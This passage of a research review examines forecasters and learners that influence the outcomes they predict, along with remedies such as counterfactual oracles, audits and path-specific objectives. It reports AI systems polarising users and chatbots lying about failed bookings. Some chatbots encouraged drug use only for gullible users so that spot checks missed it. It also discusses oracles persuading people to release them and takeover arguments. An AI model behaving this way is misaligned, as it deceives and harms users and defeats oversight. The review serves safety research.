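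Krueger and colleagues were the first to test which training methods lead a learner to use its influence. They introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's data that the learner's behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction program is trained in summer and then used on snowy roads, its data shifts, but the program didn't cause the shift. A news site's program can cause two kinds of shift, by changing who visits the site or what a given visitor likes to read.

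A hidden incentive to cause such a shift becomes revealed when the learner, given enough capacity and training, would follow it more often than chance. This is hard to check in a complicated setting, where a learner may fail to follow a revealed incentive because the task is too difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny environments in which any learner that could follow the incentive probably would.

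The first is a prediction task. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is always zero for both. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A learner passes if it keeps its second prediction near zero.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected total squared error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error on the second number but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of 1.25. As in the 30% example, a deliberate mistake lowers the total error by making the world easier to predict.

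The second environment is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues gave their learners the objective of maximising only the current reward, so a learner passes if it defects. Defection is the desired result because cooperation here means giving up reward now to improve the learner's future environment, which is what a forecaster does when it makes the world more predictable.

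Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning neural networks in which many learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as learning speed. It ranks the learners by their loss or reward on the last step of the interval.

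With this addition, many learners failed, even though neither the loss nor the rewards had changed. They failed most often when the population was large and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain a few learners that have improved their own environment by chance, and a short interval gives the program more opportunities to copy them.

### Longer horizons and past behaviour

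One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than ordinary training. A learner that cooperated early in the interval will have a better environment at the end. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer method that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the whole interval. These learners also cooperated, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

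Under population-based training, however, learners failed even with an interval of one step, when selection has no longer a time horizon than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues think selection was acting on a correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to earn a good reward now.

In one example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, because it cooperated on the previous step. The program then copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the first defector earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, while the new copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. One step later, both earn −0.5. The remaining cooperators still earn 0, so the program starts to copy them over the defectors.

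The correlation can mislead a single learner as well. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly cooperates earns 0 for cooperating and 0.5 for each of its rare defections, which raises the estimate for defecting until the learner switches. Each defection that follows another then earns −0.5, so the estimate falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

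In three of the five Q-learning runs that Krueger and colleagues display, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Ten runs in a larger set of 30 failed. In some runs, cooperation showed no sign of ending after 50,000 steps. All of these learners started with one planted memory of a bad result from defecting, and their first step followed cooperation. Without this artificial start, every Q-learner learned to defect. So the correlation can keep a learner cooperating, but these runs don't suggest that it often does so in an ordinary Q-learner.

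### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to the next copy after each step, so if a learner improves its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner now plays against another learner's last move. Defecting still earns half a point more, and selection no longer favours cooperators.

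The same logic applies to selecting forecasters. In the running example, suppose one forecaster always says 15% and another always says 30%. If each publishes forecasts for separate events, their expected losses are 0.201 and 0.210, so a principal who keeps the better scorer keeps the one who misreports. If the principal instead publishes only the 15% forecast and scores both forecasters on the events that follow, the true probability is 25.5% for both. The first still expects a loss of 0.201, but the second now expects a lower loss of 0.192. Selection rewards influence only if the forecasters who exert it benefit more than their rivals.

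Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, and every Q-learner passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news site

The third environment is a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the program predicts what that reader will click, and the site puts one type of article at the top. Readers become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. Seeing an article also increases a reader's interest in that type.

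The program is a small neural network that learns from clicks by gradient descent. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, both with and without population-based training, and used the same random numbers for both versions. Every ten steps, the population-based version replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate.

These learners became accurate faster. Their readership and their readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. In a typical run, a single type of reader made up nearly the whole readership after a few hundred steps.

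Some of this shift would happen under any training method, because Krueger and colleagues built it into the environment. To test whether selection increased it, they compared learners at the same level of accuracy, since a more accurate learner also pleases its readers more. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could take advantage of the incentive.

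The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the incentive. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so accuracy depends partly on how much the audience has shifted, and matching learners by accuracy partly matches them by that shift too. The results also held only if readers of each type started out in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual tastes. The two smaller tests are much cleaner evidence that selection can reveal a hidden incentive.

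In this experiment, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it made learning harder without population-based training. The 20 copies of the site start with identical readers, but the readers' tastes diverge, so a learner that has adapted to one audience soon has to serve a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the right answer in every copy, so moving between copies doesn't make learning harder.

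### Recommenders that plan ahead

All these learners were meant to optimize only for the current step. Some recommender systems instead use reinforcement learning over many steps. This credits each recommendation with the clicks that come later, so the training signal includes an incentive to change users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender system trained by reinforcement learning. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. One of the five kinds of user, "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking an article from each of the other two sources. Based on research on social media, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click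 their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance.

Trained with Q-learning, this time counting future rewards, the system learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more eager to read. For right-wing users it used the same strategy with left and right swapped. Centrists mostly got centrist articles, because the system had no way to polarise them.

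A rough calculation shows why the second phase can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing them instead of left-wing articles loses 0.3 expected clicks per article, or 2.4 in total. The next fifteen left-wing articles then gain 0.35 expected clicks each, or about 5 in total.

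The system used the same three phases on kinds of user not included in its training. But a much simpler program earned a similar reward by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the one that had drawn the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner kept polarising users when a safer strategy would have done about as well. The simple program is an imperfect comparison, though, because about a third of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, which accidentally polarises users too.

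Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation in a way that is useful beyond recommenders. A system exploits its influence if it would have acted differently after the same training in a world where its recommendations couldn't change anyone. A researcher can test this in a simulation by switching the influence off and training again, but can't do so with real users.

Carroll and colleagues built a simulation in which the learner gains specifically by making users predictable. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and made users choose less randomly when their tastes pointed in certain directions. Users started elsewhere on the circle. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole session. The second column below measures the value of what users chose by the tastes they had when they chose it. The other columns use the tastes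 they started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random content:

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender scored higher on the measure that companies normally track and much lower on the other two. It pulled nearly all users into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender moved them the same way, though less far, so a learner can change people considerably without being rewarded for it.

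Both simulations assume that recommendations change people in ways a learner can exploit. They show what reinforcement learning does with such an opportunity, but give little evidence of how large the opportunity is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

### Chatbots that learn from ratings

Companies also train chatbots on people's reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what could happen if those reactions came from users rather than paid raters. The score is the user's approval instead of accuracy, but the learner can still raise it by influencing the user.

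They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model, who gave some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely, and a new round began. There were four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approve of replies that support them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
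- **Booking.** Users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that they can't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they do, they have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
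- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view a user's question implied, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model almost never showed them except in some of the advice conversations. The training method had no special means of exploring, so it could only reinforce replies the model happened to produce.

The four cases involve different kinds of gaming. In the therapy and politics conversations, users already want to hear what the chatbot tells them, so it doesn't need to change them. A false booking confirmation resembles a false log entry, because users base their rating on it. But when the chatbot talks users out of a trip or into a harmful choice, it raises its score by changing what they do, though Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations have an unrealistic set-up.

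Most people in a therapy conversation would not reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. A few had a background that suggested they were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behaviour. The trained models also often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

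The backgrounds gave the chatbot a clear cue, but real users might be harder to tell apart. All of the users were simulated, so the 2% is an assumption about people rather than a measurement.

There is some evidence from real users that ratings can encourage flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably made the problem worse. This fits the politics experiment, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned to change people so that they would rate it more highly.

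### Can a pure predictor learn to manipulate?

Training rewards recommenders and chatbots for the effects of their outputs, but it doesn't do this for a system trained by gradient descent only to predict. Researchers disagree about whether that makes such a system safe. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* dramatises the disagreement at a company with a powerful prediction machine. An intern worries that the machine will choose self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician objects that the training only moves its answers closer to what has already happened and never compares possible futures. An economist likens the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making their own bets come true.

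Byrnes had raised a related worry in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*. Suppose engineers ask a predictor to complete a sentence about promising materials for solar cells, then give it articles about whatever material it names. Its answers determine what it will have to predict next. It may assign a high probability to an answer but a low probability to the inputs that answer would lead to. It should then raise its probability for those inputs. If it lowers the probability of the answer instead, it is choosing answers partly for their effects.

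A commenter replied that gradient descent wouldn't encourage this. Suppose a program could print a plea for help in place of the next word of a document, and its alarmed operators would respond by feeding it only zeros, which are easy to predict. Training would still make the plea less likely, because it would be a wrong guess at the next word and the program wouldn't be rewarded for the easy predictions that followed. According to the commenter, the predictor would end up at whichever fixed point it reached first rather than the one with the best score.

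Byrnes accepted that the training doesn't reward manipulation as such, but thought it could arise as a side effect. To guess the next word well, a predictor has to consider the wider context, including what is likely to come later. A capable predictor might begin to include its own effects in that context. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he was less concerned. He saw the backwards correction as one reasoning error among many, which a system would probably outgrow as it learned. He was also considering a predictor inside a larger AI system, and he expected the whole system to be dangerous for other reasons.

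Even with careful credit assignment, a learner can come to favor self-fulfilling predictions without reasoning about their effects. In an example from the same post, people secretly watch a program's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a rise keep coming true and its predictions of a fall often don't, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

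For example, suppose a share has a 50% chance of rising on any day, but a 70% chance if the program forecasts a chance of 50% or more, because people then buy. If the program starts at 45%, the share rises on half of all days, so the program corrects its forecast to 50%. People start buying, the share rises on 70% of days, and the program moves to 70% and stays there. Each correction only fitted the forecast to the data, and the training never rewarded the program for changing the market. The program has still changed it, and its expected Brier loss has fallen from about 0.25 to 0.21.

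What a predictor has learned by the end of training is harder to determine. One program might report its own probability estimate, while another works out which report will score best and gives that. Under a strictly proper rule, the two always agree on recorded outcomes, because no report can affect an event that is over and the honest report therefore scores best. No amount of such data can distinguish them. If people later start to act on the forecasts, and both programs take this into account, the first will report 30% in the running example and the second 15%.

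One argument is that gradient descent should more easily find a program that just reports what it believes than one that uses its influence. The second program is more complex because it needs extra machinery, such as a model of its own influence, which doesn't improve its score in training. But a very capable predictor may need to search through possible answers and understand its own situation anyway, in which case using its influence would take little extra machinery. Neither argument settles which program a given training run will produce.

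### Four pathways

Hudson lists four ways in which a learner might come to use its influence on outcomes even if nobody trains it to:

1. The model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, because someone designed it that way or because it learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
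3. The model learns only from historical data, and people then use it in a setting where it knows that it can affect the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradients.

Hudson cites a 2023 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that a powerful enough model could, in the worst case, threaten human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

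Krueger and colleagues' experiments demonstrate the second pathway, though only in small simulations. Competition between companies could plausibly have the same effect on a larger scale, but it wouldn't always favour influence. In the 30% example, a company that keeps whichever forecasting model scores best would need thousands of forecasts to detect the advantage of misreporting at an influence of 0.3, but only dozens at 0.6. Such selection is therefore most likely to matter for models whose forecasts many people act on. Each model's forecasts must also affect its own events, because models competing on the same events share the benefit.

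So far, the first and third pathways rest mainly on argument. Hudson's experiment put each forecast's effect on the principal's choice directly into the training signal, so it doesn't test whether a model would start searching for influential forecasts if the signal left that effect out. For the third pathway, Hudson cites work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who found learners that kept their skills in a new setting but used them for the wrong goal. None of those learners was a forecaster that had begun to influence its outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained their models only on historical data, so these models are the kind of forecaster the third pathway describes. But the answers to their test questions were also already known, so a model that would exploit its influence could have scored the same as one that wouldn't.

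The fourth pathway has the least evidence. Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning on a table of two actions, a method that doesn't use gradients, and ten of their 30 runs failed. But a learner that stores two numbers is much simpler than a powerful model.

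## Ways to remove the incentive

When a forecast affects an event only through a decision-maker's action, the decision-maker can ask what would happen under each possible action and keep forecasters honest by randomising the decision or using Hudson's zero-sum competition. These methods don't help a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, because it can't list everything its readers might do. It needs a single forecast, which itself affects whether the run happens.

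In the running example, the event has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and the influence is 0.3. A forecaster minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting 15%. The remedies below bring the report back to 30% or close to it, but their drawbacks differ greatly.

### Scoring only unread forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a system whose score depends only on answers that nobody reads, because people cannot react to a forecast they never see. Each time the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do, and the system scores zero whatever the answer was. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automated process waits for the event and then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

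The system can raise its score only in the hidden cases, where its answer can't affect the event. In the running example, a hidden report of p has an expected Brier loss of (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, so the best report is 30%. Even a learner that trains by trial and error would settle on 30%, since it never learns from events that followed its published forecasts. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the scheme with a familiar way of training, in which the learner keeps learning during use from a random sample of the questions people ask.

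The main drawback is a shortage of scored cases. It takes about 84 outcomes to estimate a frequency of 30% with a standard error of five percentage points. A principal who hides one forecast in a hundred has to ask about 8,400 questions to get that many. She could hide more, but she can't use the forecasts she hides. She will also be tempted to read the important ones, and then the system learns nothing from important cases. The hidden cases must also produce outcomes that answer the questions asked. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

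A small leak does little harm in the running example. If people read a tenth of the supposedly hidden forecasts, the influence in the scored cases is 0.03 instead of zero, and the best report is 29.4%. But Armstrong and O'Rourke consider more dangerous systems. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the system from confinement, after which it could get the highest possible score. Even a small chance that people would read such an answer in a scored case could make it worth giving.

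They also propose restricting a system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This limits what a manipulative answer can do, but it doesn't remove the incentive. If the forecaster in the running example could say only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, it would choose 10%, which has an expected loss of 0.202 instead of 0.21.

The counterfactual oracle can also fail if the principal, curious about a hidden answer, asks a second system the same question. The first system might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second system's answer, rather than a world without forecasts.

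Two newspapers that choose independently which forecasts to hide would have the same problem. When one newspaper's forecast of a bank run is hidden, readers have usually seen the other's. Each system then learns from events that followed the other's forecasts, much as in repeated retraining. In the earlier bank example, if both systems start above 60%, they could both end up announcing a 90% chance of a run. To avoid this, the newspapers would have to hide their forecasts on the same questions.

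### Forecasts for a world that no longer exists

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the running example, its prediction is also accurate when people do read it, because 30% is both the starting probability and the fixed point, though these two usually differ.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. If the prediction was published to investors and customers, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones. For a company that would earn 6 with the prediction hidden, the network predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that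 would be correct when published is 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic fault because anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. This is a good objection when the reader wants to plan around the number, as an investor does with a company's forecast earnings, but it is much weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. For example, a hospital deciding which patients to help needs to know their risk without that help.

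A reader can still misuse such a forecast. In the invented hospital with the 40% threshold, a counterfactual oracle would predict 30% survival for the second group, because doctors who see no forecast treat everyone. Doctors who read it would still withhold treatment, and only 10% would survive. But the oracle would keep predicting 30%, so the mismatch would remain visible, whereas retraining hid it.

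Some designs don't hide any answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which the answer disappears only in the model that the system uses to plan, and people read every real answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system how likely an event is, assuming its output is deleted immediately. The principal keeps all her forecasts this way, but she no longer has hidden cases to check them against. Also, if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any number could seem valid.

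### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply the restriction to the training process. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens after people start using its forecasts may affect the current training run or the choice between versions of the predictor. A company therefore couldn't keep whichever forecasting model had done best in use. Later events can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

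The predictor may still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, such as that publishing 30% leads to a 30% chance and publishing 15% leads to 25.5%. Separate software then decides what to publish. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, the software chooses between them using written criteria that people can inspect. If none would, it can pick one that misses by about as little as possible. In the running example, it publishes 30%. In the bank example, someone still has to write a criterion that prefers 10% to 90%, but people can see who made that choice and why.

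Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, that few possible predictors make such errors, and that training gives no direct signal favouring those few. The conclusion depends on assumptions about how rare these predictors are and how much training might favour them by accident. They set out requirements for a safe predictor but don't report training one.

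Heitzig proposes removing the choice between fixed points by having the system report a range. Whichever part of the range readers adopt as their own forecast, the resulting probability must still lie within the range. The system reports the smallest such range. Under a mild assumption about how people react, this range runs from the probability if no forecast were made to the fixed point that repeatedly correcting the forecast would reach, starting from that probability.

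In the running example, the range shrinks to 30%. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 50%, the range would be 10% to 50%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives 10% to 90%, which gives depositors very little information. Ranges are also hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, and choosing one requires knowing how people would react to every range the system might announce.

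### Reshaping the scoring rule

When forecasts are published, a principal can't fully remove the incentive by replacing the Brier loss with another strictly proper rule, because no such rule makes honesty optimal for every event. But the error stays small if the rule's sharpness is large compared with the forecaster's stake.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that exponential functions do this for yes-or-no events. If the stake at a report of p is e^(kp), the sharpness is k times as large, whatever p is. At the best report, unless it is 0% or 100%, the error is then

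Error = influence / k

For an influence of 0.3, setting k to 30 keeps the error to one percentage point. The best report in the running example is 31.4%, and the true probability becomes 30.4%. The forecaster now overstates the chance, because under this rule the score is always higher when the event happens. The principal can make the error as small as they like by increasing k.

But the penalties also grow exponentially. With k at 30, a small error near 75% is penalized about 3.3 million times as heavily as an equally small one near 25%. If the principal charges a cent for an error at 25%, she has to charge about $33,000 for the same error at 75%. Halving the permitted error squares the ratio. A program trained under such a rule would learn little about low-probability events. This may already have been the problem with Turtel and colleagues' Beta(8,8) model, even though its rule was far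 less extreme.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has this defect. The defect occurs even if the principal cares only about probabilities between 25% and 75%.

It has been proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given influence when there are three or more outcomes. For small influences, the lowest error limit that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence. With a yes-or-no forecast, the stake can keep rising in one direction because the forecast can only go up or down. A forecast over three outcomes can move in many directions, and no rule can keep the penalty steep enough, relative to the stake, in all of them.

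The principal also needs to know an upper limit on the influence before she can choose k. To choose among the standard rules, she needs to know even more. Chan compared the Brier, log and spherical scores in simulations. When forecasts moved the event's probability closer to the forecast value, none of the three scores produced the most honest forecasts for every event. When confident forecasts made the outcome less certain, the log score did worst.

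Exponential rules don't prevent the bank run either, because the forecaster would pick the highest fixed point, which is the one where the run happens. The principal could reverse this by applying the rule to the event "no run", but only if she knows which outcome she prefers.

### Dividing the influence

Another way to shrink the error is to give each forecaster less influence. Suppose the principal publishes the average of ten forecasts and scores each forecaster by the Brier loss. If one forecaster lowers their report by ten percentage points, the published forecast falls by one point and the true probability by 0.3 points, so each forecaster's influence is 0.03. If each forecaster minimizes their expected loss given the other reports, they all report 29.1%, and the true probability is 29.7%.

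Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets. If each trader has only a small weight in the market, the price ends up close to a fixed point.

The principal has to find ten forecasters and keep them from coordinating. If they agree on a common report, their combined influence is again 0.3 and they will all say 15%. Ten copies of one program might do this without communicating. Averaging also doesn't determine which fixed point the group will reach when there are several.

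### Audits

Chan considers a principal who can investigate the forecaster and impose a fine for misreporting. Audits in this model are more likely to catch larger misreports. Suppose the chance of getting caught is the square of the gap between the actual report and the honest one. A 15-point misreport then leads to a fine 2.25% of the time. If the principal uses the Brier loss as well, the running example gives:

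| Fine | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 25.7% |
| 5 | 28.9% |
| 50 | 29.9% |

A fine of 1 equals the largest possible Brier loss. Chan proves that no fine makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%, because small misreports almost never lead to a fine. Moving from 30% to 29% adds only a 0.01% chance of getting caught, while the gain from influencing the event is roughly proportional to the misreport.

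Chan's solution is to stop scoring accuracy. The principal pays the forecaster the same amount whatever happens, like a human expert's salary, but still fines dishonest reports. The forecaster then has no stake in the outcome and does best by reporting exactly 30%.

The scheme depends on what an audit can reveal. Chan admits that the model assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and a principal who had that knowledge would hardly need a forecaster. An audit could more realistically investigate what the forecaster believed. In Chan's example, a court could demand documents from a financial institution that misreported an important figure.

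But an audit of beliefs doesn't test whether the forecaster did any work, so someone on a fixed salary can skip the research, report an honest guess and pass. Chan notes that a good rule should also encourage experts to learn.

It is also unclear how to fine a program. Developers could add a penalty to its training, but only if they could find out what it believes apart from what it reports. AI researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce it by making their predictor state its reasons in sentences and give a probability for each one. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words could still go undetected.

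### Scoring the error alone

The expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the incentive to influence events comes from the second term. If the principal could subtract that term, only the forecaster's error, (p − q)², would remain. In the running example, this error is (0.7p − 0.21)², which is zero only at p = 30%. A forecaster who says 15% would incur a loss of 0.011 and gain nothing from making the event less likely.

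Boeken and colleagues prove that scoring the error alone rewards correct forecasts whenever a correct forecast exists, even if forecasts affect the event in ways the principal doesn't understand. The principal doesn't know q, of course. But she can estimate the error if she sees several outcomes under the same forecast. If a share s of n events happened, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

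If the forecaster assigns a 30% probability to each of ten similar events and three of them happen, the first term is zero and the second is 0.21/9, so the estimated error is −0.023.

A squared error can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of one can be. Even if the true probability is exactly 30%, the observed share will often be 20% or 40%, so the first term is usually positive by luck alone. The second term subtracts the average effect of that luck. When the observed share lands closer to the forecast than luck normally allows, the formula subtracts too much. Here are the estimates for an honest forecast of 30%:

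| Events that happen, out of ten | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 2 | −0.008 |
| 3 | −0.023 |
| 4 | −0.017 |
| 5 | 0.012 |

The estimate is negative when two, three or four events happen, which is about 70% of the time. Larger positive values in the other cases bring the average to exactly zero. If the principal rounded negative estimates up to zero, honest forecasters would on average be penalized for errors they hadn't made, by an amount that depended on how predictable the events were.

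The formula needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, because one outcome isn't enough to distinguish error from luck. It therefore can't be used for presidential elections and most other events that happen once. The estimate is also noisy. For ten events and an honest forecast, its standard deviation is about 0.03, nearly three times the 0.011 that the 15% report adds on average.

Unlike exponential rules, scoring the error alone doesn't reward a forecaster for choosing one accurate forecast over another. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have zero error when published, so the forecaster gains nothing by causing or preventing a run. Similarly, a forecaster gains nothing by steering a doctor from surgery to medication, but it also loses nothing by lying about how surgery would go if the surgery never takes place.

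Like calibration measures, this score does not reward a forecaster for telling cases apart. The principal can reward that skill only if she knows enough to sort the cases herself.

Boeken and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how its forecasts affect events. A forecaster with limited knowledge may still have a reason to steer. Suppose a news site's program knows that its present readers click half the time. It could attract new readers instead, whose click rate is either 20% or 40% with equal odds. For the new readers its best forecast is 30%, which is sure to be wrong by ten points:

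| Readers | Expected Brier loss | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.25 | 0 |
| New | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Under the Brier loss, the program scores better with the new readers, who are more predictable on average. If only its error is scored, it does better with the present readers, because it has already learned about them. Scoring only the error therefore replaces the incentive to make the world less random with an incentive to keep it familiar. The new incentive is small here and would fade as the program learned about the new readers. This conclusion comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

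### Restricting what counts towards the score

A principal may accept some of a learner's effects but not others. It's fine for a news site to win loyal readers with good recommendations, but most people wouldn't want it to change their politics to get more clicks. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They train a learner on an objective that doesn't count anything the learner achieves by changing the delicate part.

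One method scores each action as if the delicate part of the environment, which the agent should have no reason to change, had developed as it would have by default. In a small test, a simulated agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path, because the calculation assumes that the person is still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. So it can respond to changes in the delicate part without having a reason to cause them.

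In the running example, the delicate part is the public's reaction. If the default is no published forecast, the trainer scores every report as though the event had a 30% chance, and the learner reports 30%. If the default is a published forecast of 60%, she scores every report as though the chance were 39%, and the learner reports 39%, as in the first round of retraining. Either way, the trainer must already have a good estimate of the default probability, which is close to what she wanted the learner to tell her.

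*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's mind then doesn't increase the reward, as long as the predictions leave out the effects of changed opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) shows how this can fail. Companies usually build such models from data on past clicks. If people start reacting differently to recommended content, the data and the model's predictions change too, so the system can still affect its reward by influencing users.

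Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where selection among learners had increased the change in readers' tastes. They treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as something learners could influence. They then selected learners by the accuracy each would have had if tastes had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: tastes frozen at their starting values, tastes after random recommendations, and tastes that moved slightly towards each reader's favourite type of article. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the change in tastes, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping, by comparison, led to more change in the end.

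But tastes still changed a good deal, as they do in this simulation even with random recommendations. Removing the incentive is enough only if the learner's accidental effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. It would fail, for example, if the articles that interest a reader most also happened to radicalise them. When effects build up over several steps, experiments on real users can't isolate the part caused by changes in taste, so the trainer needs a simulation or extra assumptions.

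The same idea can protect a measurement. If a frozen copy of the original tests determines a coding agent's score, the agent gains nothing by editing the tests. By contrast, Polymarket's longer settlement window only made late attempts to influence the result less effective.

### The remedies compared

Researchers have tried only two of the remedies in this section on trained models, both times using small networks in simulations.

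| Remedy | Report in the 30% example | What it removes | What it requires | Tested on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only unread forecasts | 30% | Any gain from readers' reactions | Hidden forecasts, few leaks, no second forecaster | Yes, on 26 fictional companies; errors remained when people read the forecasts |
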